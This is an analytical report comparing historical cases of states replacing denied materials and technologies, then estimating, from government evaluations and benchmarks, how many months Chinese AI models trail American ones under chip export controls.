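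Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort*, traces the research behind both processes to fears that Chile's nitrate deposits would run out, which the British chemist William Crookes made famous in 1898, and to dislike of the Chilean monopoly, rather than to preparation for war. BASF spent years on electric arcs before giving them up in 1911. It also built a pilot plant for a barium process, which it abandoned a year later. German chemists had therefore been through most of their failed attempts by the time the blockade began.

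The remaining task was largely to build plants. BASF's *First World War* says that the government gave ammonia the highest priority once ammunition ran short in late 1914, and that Oppau's output went to the explosives industry as nitric acid. BASF opened a much larger plant at Leuna in 1917. Cyanamide production grew more than twentyfold during the war, according to Travis.

Germany fought on for four years and did not lose for lack of explosives. But using nitrogen for shells left less for fertiliser, and smaller harvests added to the hunger that the blockade caused. The Allies, who could still buy nitrate from Chile, had less reason to develop the new processes and spent years after the war trying to catch up. The blockade therefore supports the claim that denial can speed up self-reliance, as 1914-1918-Online's *Nitrate* (2014) also concludes, though only for a technology that already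 worked.

*The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) reports that the United States lost 97% of its rubber supply when Japan overran Southeast Asia in early 1942. The country had used 781,000 long tons in 1941, mostly for tyres. Its stockpile peaked in April 1942 at 634,000 long tons, enough for less than ten months at the 1941 rate.

Many officials had expected this. The government could have bought more rubber, paid farmers to grow guayule (a desert shrub that contains latex) or built synthetic rubber plants. Field blames much of the delay on Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies. Jones doubted that Japan would cut off the supply, refused to pay more than 18.5 cents a pound and waited for prices to fall. When a warehouse fire destroyed at least 15,000 long tons of rubber in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured.

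German chemists had already developed a substitute between the wars, a synthetic rubber called Buna-S, and the American version, GR-S, was essentially the same material. The US government took control of about 51 plants, and companies and universities shared their patents and research, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008). At Institute, West Virginia, builders began work on the rubber-making units in August 1942 and had them running seven months later, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

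The output figures below come from PSLC, a teaching website on polymers. Jones gave the forecast in April 1942, according to Papers Past's *Synthetic Rubber*, a newspaper report from the time.

| Year | GR-S produced (tons) | Jones's forecast for synthetic rubber (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 300,000 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 700,000 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | |

Jones's forecast covered every kind of synthetic rubber, so the shortfall in 1943 was somewhat smaller than the table suggests. By 1945 the output of GR-S alone nearly equalled the country's use of natural rubber in 1941.

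Field nevertheless thinks the programme's reputation as a miracle is undeserved. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost everything they made, and by the end of 1944 only 94,000 long tons of natural rubber were left. The country would have run out that year if the Allies had not redirected supplies from Ceylon. Americans also coped with the shortage by driving less. To save tyres, President Roosevelt's Rubber Survey Committee recommended petrol rationing, a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car.

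A rich country with a known substitute thus needed about two years to replace a single material, and it got through them on its stockpile, rationing and luck. Starting earlier would have cost little by comparison.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union's most obvious shortage in 1945 was uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had tried to buy up the world's supply of high-grade ore and believed the Soviet Union had little of its own. He guessed that the Soviet Union would need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. In 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely be ready in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans tested theirs.

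The estimate was wrong partly because the shortage was easier to fix than it looked. Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly said this saved about a year. The Soviet Union then took ore from mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia and opened others in Central Asia, using extensive forced labour. It had lacked known deposits and working mines, and a large state could acquire both if it ignored the expense and the harm to workers.

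Spies also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and a chemical plant to make plutonium. Soviet physicists could judge the stolen material because they had worked on nuclear fission before the war, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity.

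The most useful piece of information, that an atomic bomb would work, was public after Hiroshima, so Stalin could commit vast resources to building one without fearing that the idea was a mistake.

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme. The United States first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union did so about three years later, in 1955.

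### Oil in the Second World War

Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil. It had a working substitute in the Bergius process, which turns coal into petrol with hydrogen under high pressure and drew on the same kind of engineering as synthetic ammonia. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* describes the attempt to make petrol this way as the background to the merger that created I.G. Farben, the chemical group that absorbed BASF in 1925. The plant at Leuna began producing petrol from coal in 1927.

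By early 1944 German plants were making about 124,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day, including most of the air force's petrol, but this was less than 3% of American crude oil production. Germany also needed fuel in much greater bulk than explosives. The plants were enormous, few in number and impossible to hide. American and British bombers began attacking them systematically in May and within five months had cut the plants' output of aviation petrol by more than 95%. Romania, Germany's main source of natural oil, changed sides in August. German factories built more fighters in 1944 than in any earlier year, but the air force could not train enough pilots or keep its aircraft flying.

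Germany's long preparation had kept it supplied for most of the war, so one can count this as a substitute that worked until the enemy destroyed it. In the First World War, bombers had been unable to destroy Leuna.

Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from the United States until the American government cut it off in the summer of 1941. A 1937 plan to make fuel from coal achieved little because Japan lacked equipment, steel and experience, and output in 1943 was about 8% of the target. Within months of the cutoff, Japan seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. It repaired the wells faster than expected, but the oil had to travel thousands of miles by sea, and American submarines sank the tankers. By the spring of 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

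### The German reactor and the Soviet mainframe

The German nuclear programme lacked a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The two practical choices were very pure graphite and heavy water. In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbed and got a figure that was too high, probably because of impurities in his sample. At least one German physicist suspected impurities, but the army thought purer graphite would cost too much and chose heavy water.

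American physicists had run into the same problem and found that traces of boron in the graphite caused it. They got manufacturers to supply purer graphite and kept their measurements out of the scientific journals. Their graphite reactor achieved a chain reaction in December 1942. Secrecy worked in this case because the missing piece of knowledge was small and the Germans did not know they lacked it.

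Germany's wartime reactor program got almost all its heavy water from one Norsk Hydro plant in Norway. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers hit it in November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock in 1944. The last German reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, still had too little uranium and heavy water for a chain reaction.

The lack of a good reactor moderator only partly explains why Germany didn't build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small. With good graphite Germany might have had a working reactor, but a bomb would have taken an industrial effort like the American one, which employed more than 100,000 people.

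The Soviet computer industry had more time and was not under attack. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base a new family of computers on the System/360, which the American company IBM had announced in 1964. The plan seemed sensible because all System/360 models could run the same programs, so compatible machines would give Soviet users a huge library of software already written and debugged.

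The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in the early 1970s. By then IBM was selling the next generation, System/370, and the Soviet equivalents came in the late 1970s. Copying took seven or eight years each time. Western export controls limited Soviet purchases of computers and chipmaking equipment. The Soviet Union obtained manuals, software and some machines anyway, but its factories struggled to make reliable circuits and disk drives in quantity.

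People still disagree about whether copying IBM's computers made the Soviet lag worse. Soviet engineers had designed capable computers, such as the BESM-6, and some of them thought that copying IBM wasted their experience and committed the country to staying behind. Others doubted that Soviet industry could have produced both the machines and the software on its own. Central planning also gave factories little reason to improve quality, so the export controls were not the only cause of the lag.

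### Why designs stopped being enough

Fuchs's information was useful because Soviet engineers could build what he described. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has become much rarer, because weapons have grown so complex since the late nineteenth century that a state can have a weapon's designs and still be unable to build it. They use this to argue against Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness.

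A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 45,000 with 300 parts to about 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the American F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

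Gilli and Gilli argue that an imitator now needs a much larger base of laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers to use what it copies, and that civilian industry no longer provides that base. In the First World War, Rolls-Royce moved from cars to excellent aircraft engines within a year. Today, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar, and no car factory works to that standard.

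Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and can't fully write it down. It is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to produce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left.

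American submarines had very quiet propellers. The Walker spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how to make them, but the information was of limited use because Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought machines that were accurate enough from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls. Western officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had begun to quiet its boats earlier.

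Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison that includes Germany's effort to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which made every existing battleship obsolete when it was launched in 1906. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval leaders had ignored early reports about the new design. It still produced ships as good or better within three to five years, with help from the steelmaker Krupp and the German chemical industry. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, although hit rates depend on crews and weather as well as equipment.

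China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter went much more slowly, even though China had far more help. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999, recruited foreign engineers and bought Russian engines. Its J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began and 12 years after the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and software. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015 without producing one that met the J-20's needs.

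Copying saved China no time, since its aircraft and the F-22 each took about 20 years. Gilli and Gilli estimate that it saved 14 to 20% of the cost per aircraft, although the figures they quote, $100 million to $120 million for the Chinese aircraft and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16 to 30%. The commercial imitators in Mansfield's sample saved more time and money on average.

The comparison is weakened by the two imitators' different starting points. Germany in 1906 was among the most advanced industrial countries, while China in the late 1990s could assemble modern fighters but had designed none. Some of China's delay may reflect that late start rather than the complexity of the F-22. Gilli and Gilli partly answer this objection with the case of Japan, a leader in high technology that had worked with American arms makers for decades. Its F-2 fighter of the 1990s was no better than the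 American F-16 it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, raised a different objection in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He wrote that the *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies and that Japan and the United States had thought of the idea first. He considers precision-guided munitions, which China has mastered, a better modern parallel. He also pointed out that the spread of missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons depends mainly on whether states decide to acquire them, and that the article contained little about export controls or the arms trade.

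Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its day and relied on steam turbines, armour and fire-control systems that were themselves new. They argued that if it counts as a rearrangement, so does the F-22, whose stealth improved on that of an earlier aircraft. Their reply is stronger on the *Dreadnought* than on missiles. Their theory covers fighters and submarines well, but a state may be able to keep a rival's navy away with weapons that are much easier to copy. Gilli and Gilli had also criticised Michael Horowitz for writing that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the argument in *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published the article.

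Developments since 2019 have been more favorable to China. It had built more than 300 J-20s by 2025, according to 19FortyFive's *China Built 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters While America Was Arguing*, while the United States stopped making the F-22 after fewer than 200. Production totals are weak evidence of quality, and Gargagliano (2025), in *The myth of Russia and China’s peer stealth threat*, disputes that the Chinese fighters match American ones. CAPSS (2025), an Indian institute for air power studies, describes an assessment that Chinese drones are now comparable to American ones but that China's air force is still catching up in combat capability.

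Submarines show a similar trend. The Strategist's *China's deep difficulty* says Chinese submarines are noisier than American ones, and Kirchberger (2023) told a US commission that the gap in undersea technology had been large but was shrinking through sustained effort. A lag of 10 or 20 years is very different from a permanent one, but this doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli, who said that imitation had become slow and expensive and never claimed that China was bound to fail.

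### What separates the cases

| Case | What was missing | What could replace it | How long it took | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914–18 | Chilean nitrate | Nitrogen from the air | Under a year for the first supplies, over two for large ones | Enough explosives, too little fertiliser |
| United States, 1942–45 | Asian rubber | Synthetic rubber | About two years | Enough rubber, with rationing |
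| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Uranium and a bomb design | New mines, seized stocks, a stolen design | Four years | The American monopoly ended |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Oil | Petrol from coal | More than ten years, mostly before the war | Bombers destroyed the plants |
| Japan, 1941–45 | American oil | Captured oil fields | Months | Submarines sank the tankers |
| Germany, 1941–45 | Pure graphite | Heavy water from one plant | Too long | No chain reaction |
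| Soviet Union, from the late 1960s | Modern computers | Copies of IBM's designs | Seven or eight years per generation | The lag persisted |
| China, from the late 1990s | A stealth fighter | Stolen designs, Russian engines | About 20 years | In service, but probably still behind |

Knowing of a substitute helped in every successful case. Germany had a working ammonia plant before the blockade, the United States had the recipe for Buna-S, and the Soviet Union had a description of a bomb design that had already worked. But knowing what to build was never enough by itself. Germany also knew how to make petrol from coal, and Soviet engineers knew how IBM's computers worked, yet neither effort succeeded.

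States found it easier to replace a single material than a combination of skills. Suppose a follower has a 90% chance of mastering any one skill within ten years, and success with one doesn't affect the others. Its chance of mastering every skill it needs falls to 59% if it needs five and 12% if it needs twenty. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because a country that trains good engineers gets better at many skills at once. The Soviet atomic bomb doesn't fit the pattern well, since it took physics, chemistry and mining on a huge scale. But a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, so the Soviet Union could tolerate mistakes that made each kilogram extremely expensive, whereas an air force needs thousands of tonnes of fuel every day.

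How much of an input a state needs therefore matters, as does the size of its economy. America could build a new industry in two years because it had oil, alcohol, engineers and spare industrial capacity. Japan had the same chemistry available for its fuel plan but too little of everything else it needed.

States that had started work before the crisis did far better, even if, like Germany with nitrogen, they had started for other reasons. Catching up was also easier when the goal stayed the same. Ammonia was the same substance in 1917 as in 1913, and the Soviet Union had only to produce a bomb that worked. But by the time Soviet computer makers reached IBM's old level, IBM had advanced beyond it. A developer trying to match the AI frontier also faces a goal that keeps changing, and chipmaking, much like making jet engines, depends on many interconnected skills.

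These patterns are suggestive at best. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of four or five causes that often occur together, and famous cases are not a random sample. People remember synthetic rubber and the Soviet bomb because they were dramatic successes, and German oil because the failure helped to end a war. Few histories cover states that lacked an input and never tried to replace it, which makes success look more common than it is. Histories also tend to omit the many firms that simply switched to another supplier, which has the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

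A government is more likely to cut off a rival from something it believes the rival can't replace, so controls should hold rivals back more often than random shortages would. But that belief can be wrong, as it was when Leslie Groves thought the Soviet Union couldn't find enough uranium elsewhere.

The wartime cases also differ from peacetime export controls. Blockades, bombers and submarines did much of the damage to Germany and Japan, and defeat ended their programmes before anyone could see what they would have achieved with another five years. Peacetime export controls leave a rival's factories standing and let it continue its programmes for as long as it is willing to fund them.

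## How far behind AI developers short of chips have been

American chip controls have restricted Chinese AI developers since October 2022. Estimates made in 2026 of how far the resulting chip shortage has set them back range from a couple of weeks to 18 months, but most of the careful ones fall between four and eight months.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI found that the Chinese lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The scores behind that average seem to stop at the end of 2025, before most of the models discussed below came out.

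The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, two of them unpublished, and committed to those benchmarks before seeing the results. Like Epoch AI, CAISI infers a single capability score from many tests. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

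CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that the model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had released GLM-5.2 in June, six months after GPT-5.2 came out. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But Zhipu may not have been two months closer to the frontier than DeepSeek, since the later assessment did not test abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek's model had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

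The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a lag estimate only for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier, so its lag on that test was longer than AISI's range suggests. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

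*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the strongest Chinese model of the summer but does not give its lag in months. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

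Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that this assessment found a cyber lag "closer to six months", but the published text contains no such figure. The assessment's scores do suggest a lag of at least three months. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had earlier recorded 41% for GPT-5.5, which came out 12 weeks before Kimi K3. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by about three points between the two assessments.

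### Preferences and percentages

Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026, based on users' votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and called it effectively closed. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

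If the leading model had an Arena rating of 1,500, a lead of 2.7% would mean that people preferred its answers about 56% of the time. Arena ratings are a reasonable guide to which model customers will like but a poor guide to frontier capability, because they measure which answers people prefer, not which are right. Few people can tell which of two long proofs contains a mistake, though they can easily judge which of two web pages looks better. Two models that both handle everyday questions well will also get similar ratings, even if only one can do research mathematics.

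The measured gap depends on the choice of tests, even when scores don't come from human votes. The blogger scaling01 placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on an estimate of its ECI score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed a version of GPT-5.2 that was seven months old.

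*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures in which the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3%, the same as the LiveBench figure that Mint reported. Percentages like these can also mislead, because they can shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose scores follow the ECI formula, the leader's value of a(C − D) rises by 1 every six months, and the follower is always six months behind.

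| Time | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 27% | 46% |
| 6 months | 73% | 50% | 32% |
| 12 months | 88% | 73% | 17% |
| 18 months | 95% | 88% | 8% |
| 24 months | 98% | 95% | 3% |

The follower seems to close almost the entire gap in two years, even though it remains just as far behind in time. This can't fully explain the LiveBench result, because the leader there scored only 83%, and at that level the example gives a shortfall of 22%. Unless LiveBench scores rise very slowly as models improve, DeepSeek really did come close on that test.

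### Public and private tests

In DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro appears about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it two months behind rather than eight. CAISI's results partly support this. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on one science test. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

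One explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests. They can train on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident. Neither helps on a test that no outsider has seen. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek's model and well below the 61% that CAISI measured for Opus 4.8.

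But the private tests are also harder, which leaves more room for a gap between models' scores. Every leading model scores above 90% on the mathematics tests, so those tests can hardly show a large gap. On CAISI's public benchmark of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek an estimated 32%, so a public test can also show a large gap if it is hard enough. Tuning probably explains some of the difference between two months and eight, but CAISI's results can't show how much, because nobody has given the same models public and private tests of equal difficulty.

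A selective list of benchmarks can have the same effect as tuning. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the benchmarks covered vision or agent tasks, and none covered cybersecurity, biology or serious mathematics.

### When to start counting

People who agree on how good a model is can still disagree about its lag, because they may count from different dates. On Epoch AI's scale, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. After GPT-5, American developers made little progress on this scale until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153. GLM-5.1's lag is eight months if counted from GPT-5, but less than five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model that was clearly better. CAISI also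 compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference between its estimate of eight months and other estimates of four or five.

Release dates also don't show when developers first had their models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out. To adjust for this, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, which would turn an average of seven months into nine. But Chinese developers must also have their models for a while before releasing them, so the adjustment should cover only the difference between the two sides' delays. That difference is hard to estimate because nobody outside the companies knows either delay well.

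The lag also varies with the timing of model releases. It is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Assessments of individual models usually measure the lag as of that day, so they tend to give a shorter lag than an average over the whole year.

### Who does the measuring

Developers have reasons to choose tests that make their models look good, but they sometimes also have reasons to say they are further behind. In April, DeepSeek's technical report implied a lag of two months. In May, Liang Wenfeng, who was raising money for chips, reportedly told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind.

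CAISI isn't neutral either. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, it described itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

Even so, some of CAISI's choices helped the Chinese models. It ran GLM-5.2 on the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Zhipu, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it had set the model up correctly. But it tested the newest American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which shows what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

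Other published figures may not be independent confirmation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months, and ChinaTalk gives six to seven, but ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's average. CAISI's and AISI's measurements are a better check because the two institutes ran their own tests.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. This is different from the lag between Chinese and American models, though people often quote it as the Chinese lag because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The open-weight group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, but leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max.

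A licensing decision can therefore change the open-weight lag without changing anyone's abilities. The lag would fall to almost nothing if an American company released the weights of a frontier model, and it would grow if Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing theirs, but neither decision would change how far behind China is. Alibaba has already kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, according to Tom's Hardware.

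The two averages also cover different periods. The seven-month average includes the long wait before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, while the four-month average covers only 2026. In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models on Epoch AI's scale were open-weight, so the two lags should have been similar then. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from the difference in periods.

The four-month lag may also understate the gap in capability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier rose unusually fast after November 2025, so a developer only a few months behind could still score far below it.

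### Whether the lag is shrinking or growing

Epoch AI has scored most of Moonshot's models on one scale, so they form a fairly consistent series. Each lag in the table is the time from the release of the first American model with an equal or higher score to the release of Moonshot's model. The score for Kimi K3 is scaling01's estimate.

| Moonshot's model | Released | ECI | First American model at that level | Lag |
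|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | o3 (April 2025) | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 months |

The lag fell by more than a month and then levelled off, but the scores are too uncertain for this to mean much. The 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Kimi K3 would be about seven months behind at the bottom of that range and less than three months behind at the top, before allowing for any error in the American scores.

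An earlier assessment is consistent with the table. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months earlier, solved 67%. AISI's figures for cybersecurity also show a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. The lag therefore probably shrank up to mid-2026, and it was certainly much shorter than the 14 months of early 2024.

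Forecasts from the same data disagree about whether Chinese models will overtake American ones. In July, scaling01 extended the trends and projected that Chinese models would move ahead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Even without counting Mythos Preview, Anthropic was gaining 18 ECI points a year, compared with about 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot. If those rates continued, Anthropic's lead over both in ECI points would slowly widen.

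In cybersecurity the gap had already begun to widen. Early in July CAISI's best score on ExploitBench was 57%, from Mythos Preview, against 21% for GLM-5.2. By the end of the month, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76% against 32% for Kimi K3. The best Chinese score had risen by about 11 points and the American one by 19. AISI warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag was based on matching models from February and earlier, and did not cover how soon open-weight developers could match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

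The autumn figures are somewhat worse for China. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware later cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. By late November the best Chinese model had fallen well behind on the Artificial Analysis index, though Artificial Analysis had also switched to new tests on which Chinese models did relatively worse.

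The nine-month figure is weaker evidence than any of these. It is a projection of what would happen if new defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further, and Tom's Hardware does not name a forecaster or describe a method. McGuire also expects the American lead to grow over the next year, but he favours policies meant to widen it.

Chinese models' lag has stayed at roughly five to seven months since late 2025. It may have grown slightly since the summer, but the change is still within the margin of error. An increase to nine months would show up clearly. For example, no Chinese model would match Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, until June 2027.

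## Whether a shortage of chips can be made good

A shortage of chips delays a follower, but by less than the size of the shortage might suggest. The formula used earlier gives a delay of log R / log g years for a shortage of R to 1. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold shortage delays the follower by 12 months and a twentyfold shortage by about 16.

Before the American rules changed in November 2026, the Institute for Progress expected the compute available to China to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If American compute tripled over the same year, an American advantage of 16 to 1 would grow to 25 to 1 even though China's compute had nearly doubled, and China's delay would grow from 14 months to 17.

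Nobody knows China's starting point well. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The difference between the low and high ends equals about five months of delay.

### How far one input can replace another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs a producer uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to researchers, and laboratories then use 5% less compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 0.5.

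For a side short of one input, a great deal depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. A standard equation for output from two inputs is

output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is the follower's compute and L its number of researchers, each as a multiple of the leader's, and the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ). Suppose the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed to match the leader's output |
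|---|---|
| 2 | 3 times as many |
| 1 | 16 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough, since output can't exceed an eighth of the leader's |

AI Futures Project expected a 25-fold speed-up from a thousand times as many researchers, which corresponds to an elasticity of slightly under 1 in this equation. At that elasticity, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute would need more than 20 times as many researchers to keep up, though this figure would change if the equation weighted compute and researchers unequally.

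Substitution also gets easier with time, as it did for rubber in the United States between 1942 and 1944, but a Chinese laboratory planning a training run for next spring has to choose among existing chips.

### Chips from abroad

A smuggled Nvidia chip is a near-perfect substitute for a legal one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's compute. It combines two estimates, one based on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of dealers on China's grey market. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. The largest unknown is how much smuggling escapes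 notice. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that about a quarter comes to light.

Smuggling is expensive, since dealers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and governments can disrupt it. 80,000 Hours reports that after the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. In 2026, Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fall just below the American limits.

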